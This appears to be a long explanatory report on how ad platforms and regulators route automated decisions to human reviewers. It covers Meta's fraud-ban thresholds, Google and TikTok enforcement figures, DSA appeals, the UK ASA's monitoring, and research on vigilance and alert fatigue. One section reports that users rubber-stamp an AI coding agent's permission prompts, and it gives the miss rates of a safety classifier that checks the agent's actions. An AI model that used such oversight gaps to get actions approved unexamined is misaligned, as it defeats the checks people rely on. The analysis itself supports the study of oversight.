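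The fault was widespread. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* cites data from the analytics firm Varos showing that the price of a thousand ad views at least doubled for about 36% of 3,000 advertisers. Meta began refunding some advertisers on 12 May, but the amounts were inconsistent, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*.

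A limit on total spending would also have missed a failure in Meta's automated ad campaigns in February 2024. The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that the campaigns used about 75% of the daily budgets of two clients of an agency in under a couple of hours. The price of a thousand views rose from under $28 to about $250, and the ads brought in almost no revenue. Spending was still within the daily budget, so only a rule about price or pace would have escalated the case. Meta refunded the agency almost a month later and said it had fixed "a few technical issues" with its ad systems.

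In September 2025, someone placed a fake order worth about €100 million with an online shop, choosing to pay later by invoice. Google's automated bidding treated the order as real and raised ad spending to €32,112, about €15,483 more than usual. The shop's agency described the case on LinkedIn, and the trade news site PPC Land reported it. Monitoring for unusual spending alerted the agency within hours, but only after much of the money had gone. A check on the order's value could have fired before the bidding software reacted. The agency has since added an alert for days when recorded sales exceed €20,000 from fewer than 30 orders. That would catch another €100 million order, but it would miss a fake €15,000 order if the day's total sales did not exceed €20,000.

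## What do ad platforms' records show about where review effort goes?

The most detailed public evidence on how a platform treats suspicious advertisers comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters began describing in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the stories, which draw on documents written over four years by Meta's finance, engineering, safety and lobbying staff. Meta says the documents "present a selective view". Outsiders can't check that claim because they have seen only what Reuters chose to describe. But the documents cover things that platforms' published reports leave out, such as the level of certainty Meta requires from its software before banning an advertiser.

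### Meta's 95% threshold

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when that estimate was at least 95%. Likely scammers below that level could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an ad auction. Meta's staff called these surcharges "penalty bids".

Suppose the scores are calibrated and 1,000 advertisers score 0.90. About 900 of them are fraudsters and about 100 are honest businesses, and all of them stay on the platform and pay more. The surcharge depends only on the score, so it can apply without anyone reviewing the advertiser.

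A ban threshold implies a view about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm from leaving a fraudster alone, and *F* the harm from banning an honest advertiser. If those are the only two options, a ban does less harm on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

Setting the right side to 0.95 gives *F* = 19*H*, so a 95% threshold is the best choice only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster in place. That ratio is hard to defend if the harm includes victims' lost savings, but easier if the company counts only its own lost sales and angry customers.

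The surcharge complicates this calculation because a fraudster who wins fewer auctions reaches fewer people, which makes *H* smaller. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said this was the surcharge's purpose, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. That suggests the surcharge helped, though he didn't say how much. But it may burden honest advertisers more than fraudsters, because a fraudster who takes $200 from each victim can absorb a higher price more easily than a shop that earns a few dollars per sale.

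A human check is the obvious third option. A reviewer's answer would most often change the outcome for advertisers who score between, say, 0.60 and 0.95.

### Revenue limits and strike counts

Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement could cost. According to a February 2025 document that Reuters saw, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", according to another document. The limit was therefore about 4% of the revenue from those ads, and it also had to cover honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. The manager in charge had written to staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," but Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

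If staff treated the figure as a limit, it would have distorted the order in which they handled cases. Removing an advertiser who spends $10 million uses the same share of the allowance whether its victims lose $1 million or $100 million. Ranking by harm prevented per minute of review would put the $100 million case far ahead. A revenue allowance also makes the fraudsters who spend the most on ads the most expensive to remove. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month.

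Account size also affected when Meta blocked advertisers. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had received at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes without losing access. Bigger spenders can reach more people, so a rule meant to protect the public would have allowed them fewer strikes. The documents don't show how many large accounts were treated this way, or how many of their strikes were justified.

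Reviewers can only apply the policy they have, so more reviewer time would not have solved every problem. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. Even a careful reviewer would have taken no action on the other 112 or so, which a presentation described as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies.

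### Flagged ads that stayed up

The clearest description of human review in the documents concerns Meta's advertising partners in China, where review protected the advertisers. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its software flags an ordinary advertiser's ad, it often takes the ad down at once. Reuters reported that when the software flagged an ad from one of these agencies' accounts, the ad stayed up until a person had looked at it. If the staff were busy, the review could take days or never happen.

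This is human in the loop in the strict sense, but the ad stays up until a person decides to remove it, so the delay harms the public and not the advertiser. One Meta employee wrote that the wait gave scammers enough time to achieve "massive impressions". Lykouris and Weng's model of a moderation queue predicts that a review can prevent very little harm once most people have seen the ad. A platform can keep a promise that a person reviews every doubtful case and still do more harm than if it let the software act.

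Meta used the arrangement, which staff called "mistake prevention", because software takes down some lawful ads, and these errors hurt a large agency with thousands of clients more than a single shop. But fraudsters could rent the protection. In May 2025, Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese ad accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than 75% of that spending came from protected accounts. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that represented $2.8 million of the monthly total. Meta said that these numbers were not final and that it later removed many dozens of accounts.

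A Reuters reporter tested the system in November 2025. He rented accounts through resellers for $30 or less each, told them he meant to break Meta's rules, and budgeted about $300 for ads promoting a 10% weekly return. Within 20 minutes the ads began changing from "In Review" to "Active". They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people, dozens of whom enquired. In an earlier test with an ordinary account, Meta's systems had shut down flagged ads immediately.

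The experiment shows that an obvious investment scam could get through, but a failure rate can't be estimated from one advertiser's ads. It also doesn't show whether the software never flagged the ads or flagged them and left them running in a queue that no reviewer reached. Only Meta's logs could show which happened. During the test, Meta's own tools offered ten AI-generated variants of the ad, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". A 2026 lawsuit against Meta cites the episode.

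Extra effort seems to have worked while it lasted. In 2024, Meta estimated that 19% of its revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned ads. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. The team used several tools at once, including a freeze on new agencies, so the improvement can't be credited to human review alone.

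### How Meta measures success

Meta's main public evidence of progress is that users' reports of scam ads fell 58% over 18 months and that it removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 by early November. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because people decide that reporting is pointless. Users had reason to think so. In an internal document from 2023, safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Those reports concerned messages, so the rate for ads may have been different.

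The count of removed ads doesn't measure what got through either. In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. That figure can't be compared directly with the 134 million ads it removed, because it counts every showing, and Meta can show a single ad millions of times. Meta has called a related estimate, that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, "rough and overly-inclusive".

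Outside checks can also mislead if the platform knows how people carry them out. In 2024, regulators in Japan were searching Meta's public Ad Library for scam ads. According to Reuters, Meta's staff worked out which celebrity names and keywords people in Japan used in these searches, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Soon the searches found none for four days in a row. The deletions removed real scams, and Stone said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. That follows only if the searches are a fair sample. After staff have removed the scam ads that a known list of words finds, an auditor who searches with those words will underestimate how many others remain.

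National figures have a similar weakness. Taiwan made platforms verify advertisers' identities, and its digital ministry credits stricter rules with a 96% fall in investment scam ads. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same ads more often in other countries, and an employee noted that the harm would shift there too.

Before the end of 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, citing the reporting, and the European Commission formally asked Meta how it manages the risk of scam ads. Meta disputes the lawsuit's claims. The lawsuit and the request can force more documents to be made public, but neither is a finding about how Meta's reviewers spend their time.

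### Google's totals

Google publishes far more numbers about its enforcement than the Meta documents contain, but fewer about how it makes decisions. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026) lists 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed and 24.9 million advertiser accounts suspended. Of these, 602 million ads and 4 million accounts were linked to scams. About 7% of the blocked or removed ads were therefore in the category where a wrong approval is most likely to cost someone their savings. The other 93% include breaches of trademark and alcohol rules as well as some serious abuses. The totals don't show what share of their time Google's reviewers spent on scams.

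Google also claims to have stopped over 99% of bad ads before anyone saw them, but its two publications word the claim differently. In one place, the report applies the figure to the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed. The company's blog post, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026), says that its systems caught over 99% of "policy-violating ads", which sounds like a share of all bad ads. Google can't know that share without estimating how many bad ads it never found, and neither publication gives such an estimate. The report's narrower figure measures how many of the ads Google caught were stopped before they ran, and it means that as many as 83 million ran before Google took them down.

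The blog post says that by the end of 2025, Google reviewed most newly created Responsive Search Ads (ads whose headlines and descriptions Google combines automatically) instantly, so presumably without a person. It also acted on more than four times as many user reports as in 2024. Google says this speed lets its experts focus on "complex work that requires human judgment", but it doesn't say how many cases they review, how many experts it has or how many hours they spend. Its published design for reviewing ad images, which puts experts at the last stage, doesn't give these figures either.

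Google's record on mistakes looks better, at least in relative terms. In November 2025, Google announced in *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* that it had cut incorrect suspensions by over 80%, was handling appeals 70% faster, and resolved 99% of appeals within 24 hours. Waiting a day instead of several is a real improvement for a legitimate business in the first week of a campaign.

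Google doesn't give the starting number, so an 80% cut could mean that wrongful suspensions fell from 1 million to 200,000, or from 5,000 to 1,000. Some of the fall may reflect fewer suspensions overall. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that total suspensions dropped 36% in 2025, from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. If the 80% refers to a count over the same period, the share of suspensions that were wrong fell by about 69%. That would still be a large gain, but it can't be checked, and Google gives no matching figure for the opposite error, failing to suspend fraudsters.

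The speed of appeals also doesn't show how much attention people give them. When an appeal is decided within a day, a specialist may have studied the account, or software may have rejected the appeal in a second. Briefly's *Google Ads Improves Advertiser Suspension* quotes Google's liaison to advertisers as saying that "dedicated specialist teams" review accounts by hand, but she didn't say how many appeals those teams see. Google also doesn't publish the share of appeals that advertisers win. Even that figure would miss some errors, because certain advertisers must verify their identity before they can appeal, and Google refuses the appeal if they fail three times.

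### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Reversal rates are available for Europe, where large platforms must report the results of complaints under the DSA. But most of the published totals combine ads with videos, posts, comments and products.

TikTok's combined figure for ads and other content doesn't show how often people review ads. Social Media Today reports that the company removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025 and that software dealt with 93.8% of violations without human review. The total includes ads, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* noted that a year earlier TikTok had removed 1.5 million ads and 21.2 million other items in the EU, so ads made up roughly one removal in fifteen. If the proportion was similar in 2025, the 93.8%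 figure could be correct whether people handled nearly all of the removed ads or none of them.

TikTok also put the accuracy of its automated decisions at 97.6%. Its older *DSA Transparency report*, for late 2023, explains how it calculated such figures for videos and ads together. A decision counted as an error only if TikTok later overturned it, so a wrongful rejection counted as accurate if the advertiser gave up. Fraudulent ads that TikTok approved didn't affect the figure, because it covered only enforcement decisions.

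Platforms often reverse their decisions when users appeal. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard tallied reports for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million appealed decisions, or 39%. The rate was 46% at TikTok, 10% at YouTube and 90% at Google Shopping. By the European Commission's count, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the law took effect. Some platforms report ads separately, but Maynard's totals merge them with everything else, so none of these rates can be read as the rate for ads.

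The 39% reversal rate covers only decisions that drew complaints, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions. Suppose a platform rejects 1,000 ads and 50 of the rejections are errors. If 40 of the 50 advertisers affected complain, along with 60 of the other 950, the platform should reverse 40 of the 100 decisions. The reversal rate is then 40%, although only 5% of the rejections were wrong. The rate could also be low even if many rejections were wrong, for example if honest advertisers are too busy to appeal and fraudsters always do.

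TikTok's numbers are hard to reconcile even with this in mind. An accuracy of 97.6% on about 105 million automated removals implies some 2.5 million errors, yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million cases. The gap may arise because complaints can also concern decisions made by people or penalties short of removal.

A few people take their case to an independent dispute body after the platform rejects their complaint. Those bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the same half-year, and 85% went against the platform. This suggests that the internal reviews upheld some bad decisions. But there was only about one dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, and people probably pursue the strongest cases, so the 85% rate can't be applied to the other complaints.

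### How the UK's regulator searches ads

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, was created by the industry and doesn't approve ads before they run. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects published ads from social media, search engines and websites, and software selects those likely to break the rules. According to an ASA briefing, the regulator's experts receive a weekly organised list that explains the possible problem in each ad. ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* says that the experts then decide whether any action is needed.

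The system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, more than twice the 28 million in 2024, while the number of ads that advertisers amended or removed because of the ASA's work fell by 34%, to 22,383. Scanning more ads doesn't guarantee finding more bad ones. Compliance may have improved, or the ASA may have moved on to subjects where breaches take longer to prove.

The *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025* doesn't give the share of scanned ads that the software flagged. That share can't be worked out by dividing the 22,383 ads amended or withdrawn by the 59.6 million scanned, which gives 0.04%, because some of the changes followed complaints from the public and many scanned ads had nothing to do with the subjects the ASA was investigating. In 2024, the monitoring system led to 94% of the amendments and withdrawals, according to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads*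 (2025).

About 98% of the outcomes appear to involve one category, prescription-only medicines. ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* lists only 399 of the 22,383 ads as being for anything else. Weight-loss injections were a priority in 2025, and UK rules forbid advertising them to the public, so this may well be the right focus. But a large total doesn't show that a wide range of ads was covered, because software applying one clear rule to thousands of similar ads can account for nearly all of it.

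The ASA is unusual in publishing how it divides its effort. In 2012 it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 the shares were 45% and 38%. A complaint that needed no further investigation cost £62 on average, an informal investigation £325 and a formal one £1,227. A formal case therefore got about 20 times the resources of a simple one, the kind of difference a rule based on impact should produce. Of the 298 formal rulings in 2025, 68 began with the data science team. The ASA doesn't publish the cost of checking a flagged ad, so we don't know how much time an expert spends on each one.

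### Testing for misses

Most of the ASA's studies look only at what the software found. For *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), the ASA collected about 13,000 ads, of which 4,841 contained faces. The rules forbid showing people who are, or seem to be, under 25 drinking or gambling. The software flagged anyone who might be under 30, and experts judged those ads. They found clear breaches in 1.7% of the ads with faces and possible breaches in another 7.8%. The five-year margin is a good trigger because it allows for errors of a few years in the software's age estimates. But the report counts ads with older-looking faces as compliant and doesn't mention checking a sample of them, so the results would miss a 23-year-old whom the software took for 35.

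An earlier trial did include such a check. ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes how a large language model compared nearly 6,000 online ads with the UK's rules on alcohol advertising. Experts reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of those it passed. About 40% of the flagged ads had possible breaches, and the model flagged about 65% of all the ads with possible breaches.

At those rates, if 40 of 1,000 ads had a possible problem, roughly the proportion that the ASA found among ads for alcoholic drinks, the model would flag 65 ads. Of these, 26 would deserve attention and 39 would be false alarms. The model would pass the other 935 ads, including 14 with a possible problem. Reading only the flagged ads would be an excellent use of the experts' time, but they would miss about a third of the problem ads.

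The estimate of misses is the less certain of the two. In this example, only about 1.5% of the passed ads have a problem, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two, and finding one more would change the estimate considerably. The ASA doesn't give the size of its sample. Any platform could still run this test on its own ads, but Google's and TikTok's headline figures include no results from a similar test.

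The model did better on definite rules than on those that require judgement, such as whether an ad implies that alcohol brings social or sexual success. The trial's rates also count all breaches equally, so an ad for unlimited drinks aimed at students counts the same as one that claims a beer is low in sugar. The ASA says it is exploring ways to weight the model's results by likely harm, reach or impact, which would put the student ad nearer the top of the experts' weekly list.

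## What happens to attention when most escalated cases are harmless?

In the ASA's alcohol trial, about two in five flagged ads had a possible breach, so the experts could expect to find some. On a large platform, the share of flagged cases that are harmful can be much smaller. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a day, and 100 of them are harmful errors. The escalation rule catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 decisions. Reviewers then receive 90 harmful errors and 4,995 false alarms, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 cases are harmful. At two minutes each, the cases take about 170 hours a day to review, or 21 people working eight hours without a break.

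The share of escalated cases that are harmful is low because there are 999 harmless decisions for every harmful one. Catching every harmful decision would raise the share only to 2%. For half of the escalated cases to be harmful, the rule could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of the harmless decisions.

Each of the 21 reviewers would handle 240 cases a day, including about four harmful errors. The formula for the value of a review treated the reviewer's chance of correcting an error, *q*, as fixed, but *q* probably falls in a queue like this. People detect less as a long watch goes on, overlook more targets when targets are rare, and respond less to alerts after many useless ones. The evidence comes mostly from laboratories, hospitals and software development, so it can suggest the direction of the effect on ad reviewers but not its size.

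### Vigilance during a long watch

In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators missed German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people in a laboratory watch a clock hand for more than two hours and report its rare irregular movements. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes. Detections fell over time, a pattern now known as the vigilance decrement.

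Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace how researchers since the early 1960s have tried to explain the fall in detection. People's sensitivity may decline, making them worse at telling targets from everything else. Or they may adopt a stricter criterion, demanding more evidence before they report a target. *Beyond detection rate* warns that a detection rate alone can't distinguish the two. For example, an ad reviewer in the seventh hour of a shift might let a fraudulent lender's ad run because they didn't notice its fake web address, or because they noticed it but decided it wasn't suspicious enough to justify a refusal.

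Ad review is easier than Mackworth's task in some ways. His targets were brief, whereas an ad stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. A reviewer also has to rule on every case, while a radar operator could miss a submarine by doing nothing. The decline may therefore be smaller in ad review.

### Rare targets are easier to overlook

People can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long shift. In a simulated baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people overlooked 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that even trained radiologists and transport security officers are susceptible to it.

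Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They describe a consistent finding in this research: people's sensitivity changes little when targets become rare, but their criterion becomes stricter. The standard measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of harmful ads that a reviewer refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ads that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a reviewer refuses 93% of harmful ads and 15% of harmless ones. After a month of mostly harmless ads, the same reviewer refuses 70% and 2.4%. Sensitivity is about 2.5 in both months, so the reviewer is as good as before at telling the ads apart but now wants more proof.

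The stricter criterion makes sense if all errors are equally bad. If 10 of 1,000 ads are harmful, it cuts the reviewer's total errors from about 149 to 27. But the reviewer then approves 3 harmful ads on average instead of 0.7, which is a bad trade if each one costs people their savings.

The cause of the low-prevalence effect is still debated. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, the effect is more like the vigilance decrement than it would be if a change of criterion caused it.

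Feedback may also matter. In some of the earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they were right. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks showed the opposite effect, counting milder examples as targets. Ad reviewers get patchy feedback, so the laboratory figures may not apply to them.

If they did apply to the 5,085 cases, reviewers who overlooked 7% of the harmful errors would correct about 84 of the 90, while reviewers who overlooked 30% would correct 63. The second group would let the other 27 through, nearly three times as many as the 10 that the rule never escalated.

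### Alerts that keep repeating

Alert fatigue is a change in how people respond to alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for it. Clinicians might receive more alerts than they have time to sort, or they might get used to an alert and respond to it less each month. The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including 1.27 million care reminders, such as a note that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts.

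The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder per visit. So if a clinician who averaged three reminders per visit accepted 20%, the model would predict about 14% for a similar clinician who averaged four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

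These results mostly support the overload explanation, though not a simple version of it. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers found no sign that responses to six new reminders declined over time, but they cite a study in which response rates to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study is observational, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

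The finding about repeated alerts is the most useful for advertising. With AdCP's human-review flag on, the credit union's buyer would keep getting near-identical requests about the same campaign, the kind of alert clinicians tended to ignore.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts. Some staff turned alarms off, and some ignored them, including ones that could have signalled a patient's decline. A lack of complaints doesn't mean that staff are using the alerts, though. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the staff didn't rely on the alerts.

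### Why doctors override so many alerts

In a hospital, overriding an alert means dismissing it and prescribing the drug anyway. In ad review, the override rate is instead the share of reviewed cases in which a person changes the software's decision. A hospital where clinicians override 95% of alerts is like a platform whose reviewers let 95% of flagged ads run.

High override rates are common. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

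Doctors were right to override many of these alerts. Poly and colleagues reviewed studies that checked the reasons for overrides, and found that the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts, it was never below 63%. A common reason was that the patient had already taken the drug without a problem, which made the alert useless. For drug interaction alerts, the share ranged from 0% to 95%, so some hospitals had good reason to worry about overrides.

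The invented ad queue has the same ambiguity. A perfect reviewer would approve 4,995 of the 5,085 cases, or 98.2%, while someone who approved every case without reading it would approve 100%.

Better alerts don't entirely remove the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at practices that had screened out many of the unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of them, far more than in Medina, though the patients and the type of care were different. The researchers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate, but the other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

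### Approval prompts from AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents have a similar problem. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command or file change. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave the figure as 97%. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans.

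Plans may get more attention because they arrive less often, or they may just contain more to disagree with. A media buyer approving a four-week media plan is like the programmer with a plan, while a buyer approving every bid change is more like the programmer with a stream of commands.

An Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more telling than the approval rate. The testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

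That is much worse than in the baggage experiment, where people still found 70% of the rare targets. The testers weren't looking for danger, and they had their own task to finish. They also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command couldn't hurt anything they cared about, so real users may be more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some testers may have read the command and deferred to Claude's judgement. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

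Even with these caveats, 13.6% is low enough to cast doubt on any approval gate that interrupts people dozens of times an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow what the agent is doing and judge the risk of each step at the same time. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the description fits a media buyer with six campaigns to launch.

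Many users stop answering prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. A company can still count such a system as having an approval step, even though the user has permanently turned off the prompts.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to stop checking each step and start watching for problems. Blockchain News, reporting on a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code, says new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, a share that passes 40% by about 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%.

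Moving from approving each action to interrupting the agent may be a better use of attention, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. An interruption can come too late, after the agent has acted. Someone who no longer approves each action has to interrupt to stop one. The shift also may not reflect growing trust alone. Anthropic's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), says some users may simply be changing the default settings to suit themselves.

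These figures come mainly from software work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that agent use in other fields was limited in the February study. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, so it may be reasonable for them to approve requests quickly. A media buyer can't recover a spent budget and may read each request more closely, especially if there are only a few a day.

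### Noisy alerts in ad accounts

The evidence on agents that manage ads consists of practitioners' accounts. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists "noisy alerts" among the difficulties, along with confident mistakes and the delay before sales data arrive. *AI agents in paid media*, an article by the agency Propel Digital, gives an example of a law firm whose agent raises three alerts one morning. The firm's ads are appearing less often for one keyword, one placement costs slightly more, and a partner site is sending more visitors late at night. All three alerts may be accurate, but the firm's intake notes, which the agent can't see, show that 40% of recent enquiries came from people who already had a solicitor and rarely become clients. Staff could spend the morning on three minor changes and never get to the problem that is costing them money.

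People also create their own shortcuts when there is too much to review. Rooijmans (2026), in *AI Agents to Boost PPC Productivity*, says that an account can produce hundreds of new search terms a day, so people check only the ones that cost the most. Small amounts of waste on many other terms then go unnoticed. A spending limit leaves the same gap, but here the reviewers made the rule themselves.

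These accounts come from people who sell advertising services or training, and none measures how often staff ignored an important alert. They do suggest that false alarms in advertising are often accurate alerts about something unimportant, which makes them harder to filter out than errors.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Requiring stronger evidence before escalating a case reduces false alarms, but it also delays some escalations and prevents others. Optmyzr's *Can AI agents really manage Google Ads accounts* describes a script Rooijmans wrote that flagged a search term as wasteful only after 100 clicks without a sale or enquiry. A car insurer paying up to $70 a click could spend $7,000 on a term before anyone was alerted.

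Flagging after 20 clicks would limit the loss to $1,400. But suppose a good search term produces an enquiry from 3% of clicks. The chance that it produces none in 20 clicks is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so the faster rule would flag more than half of the good terms. The chance that it produces none in 100 clicks is 5%. Rooijmans later used a language model to assess what a search term means, which can improve the trigger without waiting for more clicks.

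Measured error rates for Anthropic's software check for Claude Code show the same trade-off. On its own, the quick first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and lets through 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions but lets through 17% of dangerous ones. Blocked actions normally go back to the agent, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The table applies these error rates to the 100,000 ad decisions, assuming that every flagged decision goes to a person.

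| Rule | Harmful errors escalated | Misses | False alarms | Review time per day | Share of cases that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 170 hours | 1.8% |
| First stage only | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 286 hours | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | 400 | 16 hours | 17% |

Adding the second stage causes 10 more misses and saves 270 hours of review. If reviewers are equally accurate with either queue, they still prevent more harm by reviewing the longer one. But if the long queue tires them so much that they correct only 70% of its errors, they fix 65, while correcting 80% of the errors in the short queue would fix 66. The two-stage rule would then do slightly better in a small fraction of the review time, despite having more than twice as many misses.

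The 17% is a rough estimate based on just 52 dangerous actions, and this comparison counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm than others. Anthropic found that in most of the failures it examined, the software had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. An ad agent could make a similar mistake if a person approved one $25,000 television purchase and the software treated that as permission for the next. A trigger that lets such cases through would spare reviewers a few false alarms about minor bid changes but miss some of the campaign's most expensive errors.

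## When does human approval become a rubber stamp?

Human approval becomes a rubber stamp when the reviewer approves a request without an examination that could have led to refusal. This can happen even when the reviewer is diligent and reads every word of the request. A shorter queue gives reviewers more time for each case, but a rested reviewer with half an hour for a single case can still approve a mistake.

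### One request on a quiet morning

On Wednesday morning, the credit union's media buyer has one request to approve. The agent proposes moving $15,000 from websites to television. Its summary shows that each channel received $15,000 last week, and that television produced 200 loan applications at $75 each while websites produced 150 at $100 each. The agent therefore forecasts 50 more applications from the move.

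The spending and application counts match the records, but the forecast is wrong. The credit union mailed its members a letter about car loans last week, and half of the applications credited to television came from people responding to that letter. Television produced only 100 applications, at $150 each, so the move would lose 50 applications. The agent has no record of the letter, which the buyer heard about in a meeting.

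The buyer sees the recommendation first, and people's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. A buyer dividing next week's budget from scratch might start by asking what was unusual about last week, but the same buyer is more likely to check the arithmetic when shown a finished proposal.

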